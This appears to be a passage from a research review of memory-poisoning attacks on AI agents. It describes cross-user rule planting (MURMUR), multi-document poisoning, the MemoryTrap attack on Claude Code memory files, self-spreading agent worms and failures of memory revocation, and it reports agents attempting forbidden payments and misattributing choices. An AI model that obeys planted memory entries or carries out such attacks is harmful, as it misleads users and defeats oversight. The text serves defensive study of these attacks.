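Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so their design must account for much of the difference. HERMES saves more readily and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is retrieved without having to match anything. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

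These percentages have two limits. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers supplied the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted external data, which isn't how such text would normally arrive. They also excluded stores shared by several people. The channels would work the same way in a shared store, but the later session could belong to someone who had never seen the hostile page.

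*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that content corrupted their behaviour more often when it came from another agent or a tool than when a user typed it. This suggests that these indirect routes deserve at least as much attention as the chat box. Memories that kept passages intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened the false content somewhat, and splitting it into separate facts weakened it further.

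Some indirect attacks are much less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through web pages, required an agent with searchable memory to save the same text hundreds of times. A system that removes duplicates would prevent that.

### Poisoning divided among several documents

An attacker can also spread support for a false answer across several texts that each look harmless. Suppose someone wants the bicycle-hire assistant to say that brake pads need checking once a year, when the correct interval is three months. One entry says that the firm orders pads annually, another says that hire bikes cover fewer miles in winter, and a third mentions "the yearly brake check". A reviewer could approve the first two because they are true. The third looks like a careless phrase, but a model that reads all three may treat them as agreeing on an annual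 interval.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) tested a more systematic version in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*. For each question, a model wrote five documents in a neutral style, aiming for about 120 words each, and only 19 to 29 of those words supported the false answer. One document stressed details that made the false answer more plausible, another linked the question to related ideas, a third blurred the difference between the true and false answers, and a fourth assumed the false one was correct. The fifth briefly stated the false answer, so "harmless alone" describes some of the documents better than others.

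The researchers tried this in 108 configurations, combining two question sets, three kinds of retriever, three values of k, three arrangements of databases and two answering models. They report how much each choice changed the success rate on average, rather than one overall rate. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased attack success by 7.6 percentage points and the chance that at least one planted document reached the model by 14.1 points. This makes sense because the planted documents depend on one another. Similarly, the attacks in *MemPoison* that were split over several records often failed unless the system retrieved those records together.

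Adding a clean copy of the database alongside the poisoned one lowered attack success by an average of 8.4 points. When the copy was poisoned too, attack success rose by 11 points, to about 2.6 points above its level with a single poisoned database. A second source of correct information therefore helps only if the attacker can't also write to it. For example, keeping two team wikis might provide little protection against a colleague who can add entries to both.

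Attack success also depended on the retriever and the model. A retriever that used links between documents reduced it by 6.4 points, while using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout raised it by 8.8, partly because gpt-oss-120b less often declined to answer. Embedding-based retrieval seemed to help on average, but it helped less on MS-MARCO with k = 5. Results varied a good deal around these averages, so the averages don't establish that any one retriever is safe.

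Pereira and colleagues also found that the divided documents looked much less suspicious than those of an ordinary poisoning attack. Many of the points in their suspicion measure come from sentences that state the false answer outright, which the attack was designed to use as little as possible. The low score therefore partly reflects the choice of measure, and a mechanic might still notice something odd about the brake-pad entries. Still, the result shows why a filter that examines each document separately could miss the pattern.

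In a shared store, an attacker could also submit the five documents through five accounts, or over several months. Pereira and colleagues didn't test this, but their method doesn't require the documents to arrive together or come from the same person.

### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint described how such an attack might work in everyday use. In the example reported in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains text too small or too badly placed for a person to see. The hidden text names a company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

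This attack on a traveller is hypothetical. TechRadar adds that memory poisoning has worked in demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Dash and colleagues refer to real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. This is good evidence that commercial products have been vulnerable, but it doesn't show how many people have been harmed or how often attackers try.

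David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers aren't using the technique broadly yet and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. He expects attackers to adopt it as "a quiet form of persistence", a way to keep influencing a system without leaving a program running on it. Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight predicts that some attackers will spread their attempts over many interactions to avoid detection, much as Pereira and colleagues spread theirs over documents.

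Those forecasts come from people whose companies work in security, and no one in the article gives figures for actual attacks. A low count of known cases would be only weak evidence of safety. Kasabji notes that there may be no malware, stolen password or compromised account for the usual security tools to find, and O'Connor says the effects may take weeks or months to appear. By then, whoever gets the bad answer may have no reason to connect it with something a colleague typed or a page an agent read long before.

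## Why does a model apply one user's rule to another user?

When Jonas's agent retrieves Mira's entry, her text crosses two trust boundaries, from the store to the model and from her context into his. Developers have trained models a lot to guard against untrusted outside text, but very little to keep one user's wishes apart from another's.

### How a model tells one kind of text from another

A chat model receives its prompt as a list of messages, each with a role. The system role is for the developer's standing instructions, the user role is for a person's requests, and the assistant role is for the model's own replies. Results from tools, such as a web search or a database query, arrive separately. Developers train models to prioritize system text over user text and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. They do this to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides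 instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.

These roles don't separate one user from another. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the examples used to train models to follow instructions normally have a single user role. Training on human preferences then usually reduces what people want to a single score. The chat interfaces tested in the paper had no separate roles for different people, so everyone's requests had to go into the one user role, each labelled with a name. Mira and Jonas therefore reach the model as two names in one user's messages.

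A colleague's rule looks more legitimate than one from a web page. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a defence against prompt injection can rely on a clear ranking of trusted instructions above untrusted data. But an agent that works for a team has to accept instructions from several people, and a filter that flagged every instruction from a colleague would block much of the team's ordinary work.

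A stored entry can omit even the user's name. An EHRAgent entry, for example, need not include the fact that its worked example came from a different user, or that this user had a special reason for solving the problem that way.

Keeping the name would help, but it is only more text in the same prompt and can be false. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares AI agents with operating systems, examined how coding agents receive reports from their helper agents. It found that Claude Code rewrites forged sender headers and Gemini CLI encodes the report so that it can't pass for a header, but in Codex CLI a forged sender line looks the same as a real one. None of the agents verifies who sent the report. Those reports come from software, but a name in a chat history has the same weakness unless the system checks it.

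Models also make mistakes when the names are genuine. Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave 26 models requests from several labelled users and told the models how much authority each user had. Conflicts between users lowered the accuracy of nearly all the models, including recent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out 94.2% of requests correctly when the users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. The models could see these conflicts because they received all the requests together. Jonas's agent has a harder task, because nothing in his question or in Mira's saved query shows that he and Mira disagree.

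### Poisoning a shared conversation

Patlan and colleagues studied deliberate exploitation of this, which they call cross-user poisoning. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send the agent messages but can't edit or delete the history. The messages set up a rule that stays in the shared history, and the agent later follows it while helping someone else. The MINJA attack plants false worked examples instead.

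They define success by the agent's actions:

∃ u ∈ U_benign, t′ > t₀ : S_mal ⪯ Π(W_t′)

Here U_benign is the set of honest users, and W_t′ is the record of the agent's tool calls at step t′, while it serves the honest user u. Π extracts the sequence of actions from that record, S_mal is the sequence the attacker wants, and ⪯ means that the attacker's sequence appears in the agent's. The condition t′ > t₀ means that this happens after the attack. A reply that only mentions the rule doesn't count as a success, and neither does an action the agent performs for the attacker.

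MURMUR tests this at scale by turning existing tests for single-user agents into group sessions. Its 111 tasks cover airline bookings (50), office work with email, calendars and files (40), and a simulation of Slack (21). There are 14 attacker goals. The airline tasks need two people to cooperate. In one, Anya wants to know how many suitcases she may take, but only her companion Raj has the confirmation number. GPT-4.1-mini plays the users. Each simulated user sees only the messages about their own task, while the agent sees everyone's, including the attacker's.

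The table shows the share of trials in which the attack succeeded. Each session contained one attack and one ordinary task. The last column shows the results after adding a filter, made by the security company Protect AI, that scans incoming messages for signs of prompt injection.

| Model | Office | Slack | Airline | Average | Average with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 69.4% | 43.3% |
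| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.5% | 46.7% | 68.7% | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.2% | 3.0% | 47.3% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 56.3% |

The filter made the attack less successful against every model, but it still succeeded in more than half of trials with Claude Sonnet 4. Patlan and colleagues calculated the filtered rates by removing the attack messages that the filter flagged and counting again. An attacker who reworded those messages until they passed might do better.

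The attack worked best on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the two models that completed the most ordinary tasks. But GPT-4.1-nano's results don't fit the explanation that a weak model resists because it can't carry out the attacker's task any better than its own. In sessions with three tasks and no attacker, GPT-4.1-nano completed 52% of the Slack tasks and only 12% of the airline tasks, yet the attack worked far more often in the airline setting.

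These figures have weaknesses. An appendix lists 40 office, 21 Slack and 20 airline tasks for this experiment, so the rates seem to be based on 81 of the 111 tasks. It also gives a second airline figure for GPT-4.1, 74%, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. More importantly, the test messages posed as official notices and imitated the layout of other speakers' entries, rather than resembling a plain request from a colleague. The rates therefore show what a user can achieve by impersonating someone in authority. An honest-looking request under the attacker's own name might work less often.

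### Comparison with ordinary prompt injection

Patlan and colleagues compared their attack with ordinary prompt injection in the office and Slack settings, which come from AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite for prompt injection. In the ordinary version, the attacker had the same goals, but the instructions were in material that the agent read through its tools. This succeeded in at most 3.8% of trials with any model. Claude Sonnet 4 followed these hidden instructions in 0% of office trials and 1% of Slack trials, compared with nearly 80% and over 95% when the instructions came from another user.

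This is good evidence that training a model to distrust tool results does not protect it from its other users. The size of the gap is less certain because AgentDojo's attack wording had been public for more than a year, so developers could have trained against it, whereas the cross-user messages were new. Impersonating an official may also have made those messages more persuasive. A fairer comparison would use new wording of similar strength for both attacks. GPT-4.1-nano showed almost no gap in Slack, where it followed 1.9% of the hidden instructions and 3% of those from another user.

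### One rule, several tasks

A planted rule can keep working after the attacker has left. In each session run by Patlan and colleagues, an attacker planted a rule, and then five ordinary tasks ran at the same time. According to the counts in their appendix, the rule changed at least one task in 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of office sessions and 86% of airline sessions. (The paper's main text swaps the office and airline figures.) Among the sessions where the rule changed any task, it changed at least four in 54% to 60%, depending on the setting, and all five in 27% to 44%.

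The averages combine models with very different results. In the office setting, the rule affected all 48 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4 and reached all five tasks in 39 of them. With GPT-4.1-nano, it affected 12 of 48 sessions and never reached a second task. The rule may persist partly because each time an agent obeys it, the shared history gains another example of an agent doing so.

The number of affected tasks also rose with the number running at once, from one to about 3.4 out of five. Patlan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle to separate overlapping tasks. Part of the rise is automatic, because a session with one task can have at most one affected task. Their sessions without an attacker are better evidence. Across the three settings, GPT-4.1 completed 67% of tasks when it handled one at a time, 72% with two and 62% with five. An agent seems to benefit from a little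 shared context, perhaps because it can reuse what it has already looked up, but it starts to confuse tasks when it handles more of them.

### Tests on Continua and ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues also tried the attack on two existing systems. Continua is an assistant that joins group chats, and ElizaOS is a framework for building agents that can do things such as transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers added both to their own server on Discord, a group chat service, and played all the users themselves.

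Continua had safeguards against applying one person's instructions to another. The researchers bypassed them, and Continua then applied a rule from one account when writing another account's reminder, which added an outside link to it.

ElizaOS blocked many simple attempts and kept them in its history, where the record of refusals made the agent more likely to refuse again. It was vulnerable because it reloaded recent messages from all users without verifying who had written them, and used one memory across several platforms. A rule planted on Discord later redirected a transfer that a different user requested on the social network X. Patlan and colleagues describe the agent as transferring actual cryptocurrency, but the transaction they show was on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no real value. They don't report how many attempts either attack needed, so the tests show only that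 such systems can be vulnerable.

### Separating users by task

Patlan and colleagues tried a defence that limits what the agent can read. When a user first writes to the agent, the small model GPT-4o-mini classifies the message as part of an existing task or the start of a new one. From then on, the agent can read only the history and tool results of that user's group. The read operation R therefore depends on who is asking, whereas with a shared history it does not.

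This defence reduced attack success to zero in all three settings, but its effect on ordinary work varied. GPT-4.1's task success fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in Slack and from 46.7% to 44.1% in the airline setting, but rose from 72.0% to 75.1% in the office setting. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses to sorting errors, which can cut users off from context they need.

The zero result applies to attackers who end up in a different group from their targets. Anyone inside a group can still plant a rule for its other members. Patlan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who writes a first message to match the target's task, and they note that someone with several accounts could try to enter several groups. Security would then depend on how well a small model sorts messages written to mislead it.

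Grouping by task probably would not help Jonas, because his question is so similar to Mira's that a good classifier would put them in the same group.

### When nobody attacks

Rules can also carry over from one user to another by accident, even among people who trust one another. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination. One user adds something that is right for their own purpose, the system stores it, and the agent later applies it to another user and gives them a worse answer.

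*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, proposes that a write to a shared store should preserve or narrow an entry's scope, and never silently widen it. By that standard, the fault is that automatic storage silently widened the scope of Mira's rule.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues wrote 34 harmless conventions that a user might add to a request. They used 25 with EHRAgent (11 on the hospital database MIMIC-III and 14 on eICU) and nine in MURMUR's Slack simulation. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks and ran each pair three times, using GPT-4o as the agent.

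Each test compares the same later request with and without the earlier interaction in the store. In the notation of the three operations:

S⁺ = W(S, u_s, x_s, y_s, a_s)

(y⁻, a⁻) = f(u_v, x_v, R(S, u_v, x_v))

(y⁺, a⁺) = f(u_v, x_v, R(S⁺, u_v, x_v))

The subscript s marks the source user, who introduces the convention, and v marks the later user. S is the store before the source interaction, and S⁺ is the store after it. The agent answers the later user twice, producing y⁻ with S and y⁺ with S⁺. If y⁻ is right and y⁺ is wrong, the added interaction is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed. The researchers kept only later tasks that the agent completed correctly with S, so its ordinary mistakes couldn't inflate the result much.

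The added interaction changed the outcome in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% in Slack. For the two hospital databases, the researchers compared each answer with the known correct one, but in Slack, another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the earlier user's convention.

### How "last year" changes its meaning

One of the eICU conventions concerns the phrase "last year". Yang and colleagues illustrate it with three users who ask for a count of patients and receive the answers 0, 2 and 2. This could happen if, for example, it is 1 October 2026 and the database has two admissions, on 12 February and 3 June 2026.

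| User | Request | Admission dates the agent counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Count patients last year | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | 0, correct |
| B | Count patients last year (past 12 months) | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 | 2, correct |
| C | Count patients last year | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 | 2, wrong |

User B has explained what they mean, and the agent writes code with the right dates for B. The system saves B's question with that code. User C's question is so similar that the system retrieves B's entry, and the agent copies its date condition. C means the calendar year, as A did, so C should get 0 but gets 2. That number looks reasonable, and C never sees that the date condition came from B.

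B was careful to explain what the phrase meant, and so got a correct answer. The system then reused B's explanation for C without the reason behind it, which made C's answer wrong. If B had left the phrase vague, the system would have had no rule to reuse.

In a working store, A's correct solution might be there too. Its wording is identical to C's, so it would score higher than B's, and the agent would see two conflicting examples. The experiment didn't include this situation. EHRAgent started with four entries, gained a fifth from the source interaction, and retrieved four of the five. Sunil and colleagues found that correct entries about the same patient greatly weakened MINJA, and they might weaken accidental contamination as well.

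### Three kinds of misapplied rule

Yang and colleagues sort the conventions by what they change. In semantic contamination, the agent adopts another user's meaning for a word or phrase, such as "last year." In Slack, a user agreed with the agent that the channel #general was for official announcements only. A later user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, but the agent posted it in #random, where it reached half as many people.

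Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user needed hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard. A later user asked how many visits a patient had made and received "nonzero" instead of 1.

In procedural contamination, the agent applies one user's way of working to another user's request. For example, one user wanted the most frequent medical procedures ranked by the number of different patients, counting repeat procedures on one patient once. A later user who asked for the most frequent procedures got that ranking instead of one based on all occurrences. Mira's rule is perhaps closest to a Slack example in which the agent learned to skip messages with links when counting a user's activity. Her rule could also count as semantic contamination, since it changes what "out of service" means. Yang and colleagues acknowledge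 that their categories overlap.

In each cell of the table, the left figure is the contamination rate with ordinary storage, and the right figure is the rate when a program cleans each interaction before it is stored.

| Kind of rule | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
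| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

With ordinary storage, rules about format and processing caused far less trouble in Slack than in the hospital databases. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because an unwanted line at the end of a message rarely makes it wrong, while rounding a number can. The figures for single types are rough because each convention produced at most nine runs, so a type with three conventions has at most 27. The researchers also set GPT-4o's randomness to zero, so the three runs of a pair probably often gave the same result.

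### Why cleaning the text leaves the rule in the code

The cleaning method is Sanitized Shared Interaction (SSI). Before an interaction enters the store, GPT-4o rewrites it to keep the main task and the facts but remove personal preferences, local definitions and special instructions. If GPT-4o can't safely separate the two, the system stores nothing. For EHRAgent, Yang and colleagues also added fixed rules that strip remaining traces. SSI changes only what the system writes, so anything it misses remains available to every later reader.

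In Slack, the stored material is conversation. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% because SSI removes the sentence that sets out the convention and the agent's reply agreeing to it, which leaves the later agent almost nothing to copy.

EHRAgent's entries also contain code. In the failures that Yang and colleagues examined, SSI removed the user's special instruction from the text but left the code unchanged. The agent then retrieved an entry with a question that looked ordinary and code that still applied the rule. In Mira's entry, SSI might delete "Leave out repairs that took less than a day" from her question but keep the condition in her database query that excludes those repairs. Cleaning could make such an entry more misleading, because the deleted sentence was the agent's best clue that the query contained something unusual.

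One case concerns a patient's breathing rate. The source user wanted the change between the first and last measurements, without a plus or minus sign, but the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest measurement from the highest. SSI removed the request for an unsigned number but left the code. A later user who asked for the ordinary change got 26 instead of −1. The source user's rule would have given 1, so the entry passed on a programming error as well as that user's preference.

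How much contamination remained depended on the kind of rule and on the database. A rounding rule may occupy one function call and a changed definition one condition, so a program that edits code could in principle find and remove them. A rule about procedure can shape the whole query, including which tables it combines and in what order. On MIMIC-III, contamination by rules of this kind fell only from 44% to 41%.

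SSI nearly eliminated transformation contamination on eICU but left most of it on MIMIC-III, even though the rules were similar. Yang and colleagues attribute this to MIMIC-III's greater complexity. It has 17 tables, and more than half of the queries combine at least three of them, so the agent has more reason to copy saved code than to write its own. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They could have done so by giving the agent simpler questions about the same database.

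Complexity also affected whether users could notice a failure. On eICU with ordinary storage, 98% of failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, 41% of failures produced no answer, probably because the borrowed code no longer ran in a more complicated query. Copied code that runs without errors, as in Mira's query, is more dangerous because the user gets no sign that they should try again.

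Yang and colleagues suggest labelling entries with their user, task and scope, checking an entry again before another user's agent relies on it, or having the agent write new code from a cleaned description. They didn't test these ideas. Writing new code each time would remove inherited conditions but lose some of the benefit of saving solutions. In their experiments with SSI, they measured how much contamination it prevented, but not how much useful material it removed.

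### How often this would happen in practice

The rates of 57% to 71% are estimates of how often an agent goes wrong once it encounters a relevant rule that doesn't apply. They don't measure the share of all answers that a shared store makes wrong, because the tests were built to produce and detect this error. Yang and colleagues designed each convention to cause a checkable error if someone else's agent reused it. They also chose later tasks on related subjects and wrote the hospital questions so that the system would retrieve the source entry.

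The overall rate also depends on how often that happens. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions a day and that 2% of them retrieve an entry with a rule that doesn't fit the reader. If the agent wrongly applies the rule 60% of the time, the expected number of bad answers is:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 12 a day

If 0.1% of questions retrieve such an entry, there are 0.6 such retrievals a day, or about four a week. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Patlan and colleagues measured this share in a real organisation. It would probably be higher where several departments ask similar questions for different purposes, as at the bicycle-hire firm, and lower where everyone follows the same definitions.

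### Evidence from newer models

Both studies used models released in 2024 and 2025, and neither seems to have a published replication with newer ones. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites both but studies assistants with separate private memories, where the attack spreads through documents that users exchange. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports successful memory poisoning with the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, and *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) finds that harmless conversations can distort an assistant's memory of a single user. None of this work shows how often a current model would wrongly apply one user's rule to another user.

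The closest recent evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested four models from 2025 and 2026. In one version of their system, agents could retrieve other users' preferences as well as shared lessons. The system labelled each preference with its owner, reserved seven of the ten places for the current user's preferences, and told the model to give those priority. For shopping and travel tasks, it also told the model not to copy another user's exact choices.

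The agents sometimes followed the wrong user's preference even when the prompt labeled whose preference it was. In one such case, a user had a stored preference for extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered the drink hot because another user had once ordered it that way. The agent then attributed the choice to the recipient's own earlier preference. In another such case, an agent followed a different user's preference and booked a business-class flight for someone who should have flown economy.

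Hu and colleagues used a model to audit the failed tasks in which an agent had seen other people's preferences, and confirmed this kind of mistake in about 3.4% of them, both in the shopping and travel tests and in the coding tests. The highest rate for any one model was 10.7%, for Gemma 4-26B on coding. These rates are much lower than those Yang and colleagues found, but they don't show that newer models have largely solved the problem. The audit covered only failures, counted a case only when three repeated judgments agreed, and may have missed some cases in its first screening. The system Hu and colleagues tested also had labels and warnings, which EHRAgent lacked.

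The standard form of ShareMem lets agents share methods but keeps each user's preferences separate. A shared lesson specifies which preferences to look up, and the agent can look them up only in the current user's memory. With all four models, the standard form scored higher on coding than the version with open preferences (57.6 versus 50.1 out of 100 for Gemma 4-26B) and had a higher average success rate on the shopping and travel tasks.

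At the bicycle-hire firm, the shared entry could contain instructions to count each bike once and to find out whether short repairs matter to the person asking. Mira's answer would stay in her own memory, and Jonas's agent would have to check his memory or ask him. But the system would first have to identify the condition in Mira's query as her preference rather than part of the method. SSI often failed to remove such conditions from saved code, and ShareMem also relies on a model to separate the two.

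## How far can a bad entry spread, and can it be withdrawn?

When a model rewrites Mira's query as a shared lesson, any mistake in its wording crosses the trust boundary from model to store, where other models can read it. Model-written entries are common. In tests for *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing agent memories, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue. Memory programs of this kind show the model related older memories while it writes, so it builds new memories partly from old ones.

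### How a guess becomes a rule

Suppose a mechanic at the bicycle-hire firm tells the assistant, "I think we check brake pads about once a year." The correct interval is three months. The guess could pass through the store like this:

1. The system saves the conversation, including the words "I think".
2. At the end of the week, a model summarises the workshop's entries and writes "Brake pads: check yearly", leaving out the mechanic's name and doubt.
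3. Jonas asks how often bikes need to come in for their brakes. His agent retrieves the summary and answers "once a year", and the system saves that answer.
4. A colleague asks for a maintenance plan. Another model retrieves the summary and the answer to Jonas, treats them as two sources that agree, and schedules yearly checks. The system saves the plan too.

The plan seems to have two sources, but both come from one mechanic who wasn't sure.

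Lin and colleagues divide the life of an entry into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. The mechanic's guess loses its source and uncertainty in the store phase, when the system compresses and merges entries. Lin and colleagues warn that turning an entry into a general lesson can also raise its priority in later searches and make it look more authoritative. When the system then shares the lesson, it reaches people who cannot tell that the mechanic was guessing.

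A model can also broaden a statement when saving it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to go ahead without checking. The agent saves this as "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions", which could apply to every later task. Even if a note keeps its original limits, an agent may infer a broader rule when reading it.

### When a model's own mistake comes back as evidence

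The original error can also come from the model. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions forbid it to pay for a changed booking with travel certificates. It tries anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent mistakenly concludes that it did the steps out of order, and saves advice to reorder them and try again. A later agent that retrieves this advice will attempt the same forbidden payment.

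Deleting the advice may not end the problem. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out that the later agent's attempt is also recorded, and a model that draws lessons from that record may write the same bad advice again. They call this error reproduction.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Some agents stored only records of past attempts, while others also stored lessons drawn from them. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time with past attempts alone and 49.3% with lessons added. The lessons lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. A third design, which wrote fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it, averaged 59.9%. Stored lessons therefore seem to have done harm, but error reproduction may not be the cause, since the extra text could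 also have crowded out more useful examples. Wang and colleagues say only that the links they found between earlier and later lessons are consistent with error reproduction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied what happens when an agent keeps adding its conclusions to a store that never deletes anything. If f is the share of records that are false, n is the number of records, and G is the chance that the next one is false, then each new record changes f on average by about:

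(G − f) / n

The share of false records therefore grows whenever the model's new records are false more often than the existing ones. If 60 of 100 records are false and the model writes a false one 80% of the time, the share rises by about 0.002 on average with each new record. In the experiments, most stores ended up either almost entirely false or largely free of false records. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, false records took over in all 20 runs.

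One safeguard is to save a new record only if it agrees with the existing ones. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the false share reached about 99% with every model, because the rule protected the false majority. The same could happen with the brake pads. The guess, the summary, the answer to Jonas and the plan all support a yearly check, so the rule would reject a single correct entry.

These experiments don't show how often ordinary stores fail this way. Many of them began with stores that were already 90% false, and they retrieved records at random. Switching to ranking by embeddings changed the rate of takeover by 50 percentage points. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% of the time for those they had learned best. This probably matters for private stores, because a model is unlikely to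 have learned something like a firm's own maintenance schedule in training.

Other evidence in the store can limit the damage from a bad entry. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports tests in which researchers inserted errors into an agent's memory of text and images. False values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or images did. The errors were also hard to trace. Asked to find the fault without being told its answer was wrong, the model found no problem in two thirds of cases. When told, it mostly blamed the way it had answered rather than the false record, because the record appeared to support the answer.

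### Spread through files that agents load automatically

An entry spreads more easily if agents load it without searching for it. The Claude Code flaw described earlier, which OWASP calls MemoryTrap, worked this way. According to Cisco, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, and a hostile package could overwrite those files for every project on the machine.

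Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning. The package also changed settings outside the memory files, including one that switched automatic memory back on after a user had turned it off. Clearing the memory files alone would not have undone the attack.

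Anthropic released its fix in version 2.1.50. It told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, that programs running under the user's account may change memory, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. That position is defensible for a tool on one person's computer, but it would be harder to defend for a shared store, where one person's careless installation could change the answers that colleagues receive.

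Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory can pass to other users and to an agent's helpers. Cisco's own account doesn't demonstrate either kind of spread.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, demonstrated spread between agents. A worm is a program, or in this case a text, that causes each system it reaches to pass it on. They tested three open-source agent frameworks in a closed environment and withheld the names because the makers were still working on fixes. All three save notes, memories or task lists that the agent later loads automatically. After a single hostile message, an agent saved a version of the worm's text, reloaded it on a schedule and sent it to a shared channel, where the next agent did the same.

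Each chain reached three agents without any human action after the first message, and one chain crossed from one framework to another. Zha and Wang also produced text that was more likely to keep its effect after being summarised, so summarising is not a dependable defence. Turning off messaging in one framework stopped the spread but left the first agent infected. The text could still spread when file writing was turned off, though it no longer persisted.

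The study reports which attacks worked but not how many attempts each one took, and it covers only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which are now old. It is good evidence that such worms are possible, but weak evidence about how far one would spread among current agents.

### Marking an entry as withdrawn

When a newer fact replaces an old one, many memory systems mark the old fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so that an auditor can later see what the system held at the time. This is called soft revocation. It works only if the system checks the mark whenever it retrieves entries, so that a model never receives a withdrawn entry as current guidance.

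Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems do this. They loaded each with an old policy that allowed something harmful and a new policy that forbade it. In one scenario, the old policy let a software release go ahead with one reviewer's approval. They then asked an ordinary question and gave the retrieved text to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each pairing of nine scenarios with nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 27B.

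In some tests, the researchers wrote both the old and new policies into the store and, where the system allowed it, marked the old one as withdrawn. In others, they gave the system plain text saying the policy had changed and left it to determine what to withdraw.

| System | Old policy marked by the researchers | Change described in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the old policy | Recorded the withdrawal in 4 of 9 scenarios |
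| mem0, default settings | Withheld it | Recorded it in none |
| mem0, filter switched off | Returned it | Recorded it in none |
| langmem | Had deleted it | Recorded it in none |
| cognee | Had deleted it | Recorded it in none |
| Zep | Could not accept such a mark | Recorded it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark from applications |

Shen and colleagues conclude that no system enforces revocation by default. That conclusion is too broad for the first kind of test, in which mem0's default settings worked, but fair for the second, which is closer to how users report changes to a shared store.

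Graphiti, and mem0 with its filter off, returned the policy marked as withdrawn for every question and ranked it above its replacement. The models then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. The prompt contained the text of both policies but no dates or withdrawal marks, so the models had little basis for telling which policy was current. Shen and colleagues think the old policies ranked first because similarity search favoured their more absolute wording.

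| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes withdrawn entries before the model reads them | 0% |

The filter is clearly the best of these, but it works only if there is a mark for it to read. For systems without one, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictions among the retrieved facts and withholds the older one. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and on two other systems it did slightly worse than no defence. An early version used search rank to guess which fact was newer. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

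### Decisions that outlive the withdrawn entry

An agent may save a decision based on a withdrawn policy. The decision is a new entry with no withdrawal mark, so the filter lets it through. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving the unsafe decisions and giving new agents related tasks. When they wrote the decisions directly into the store, the new agents acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of runs, even with the filter on.

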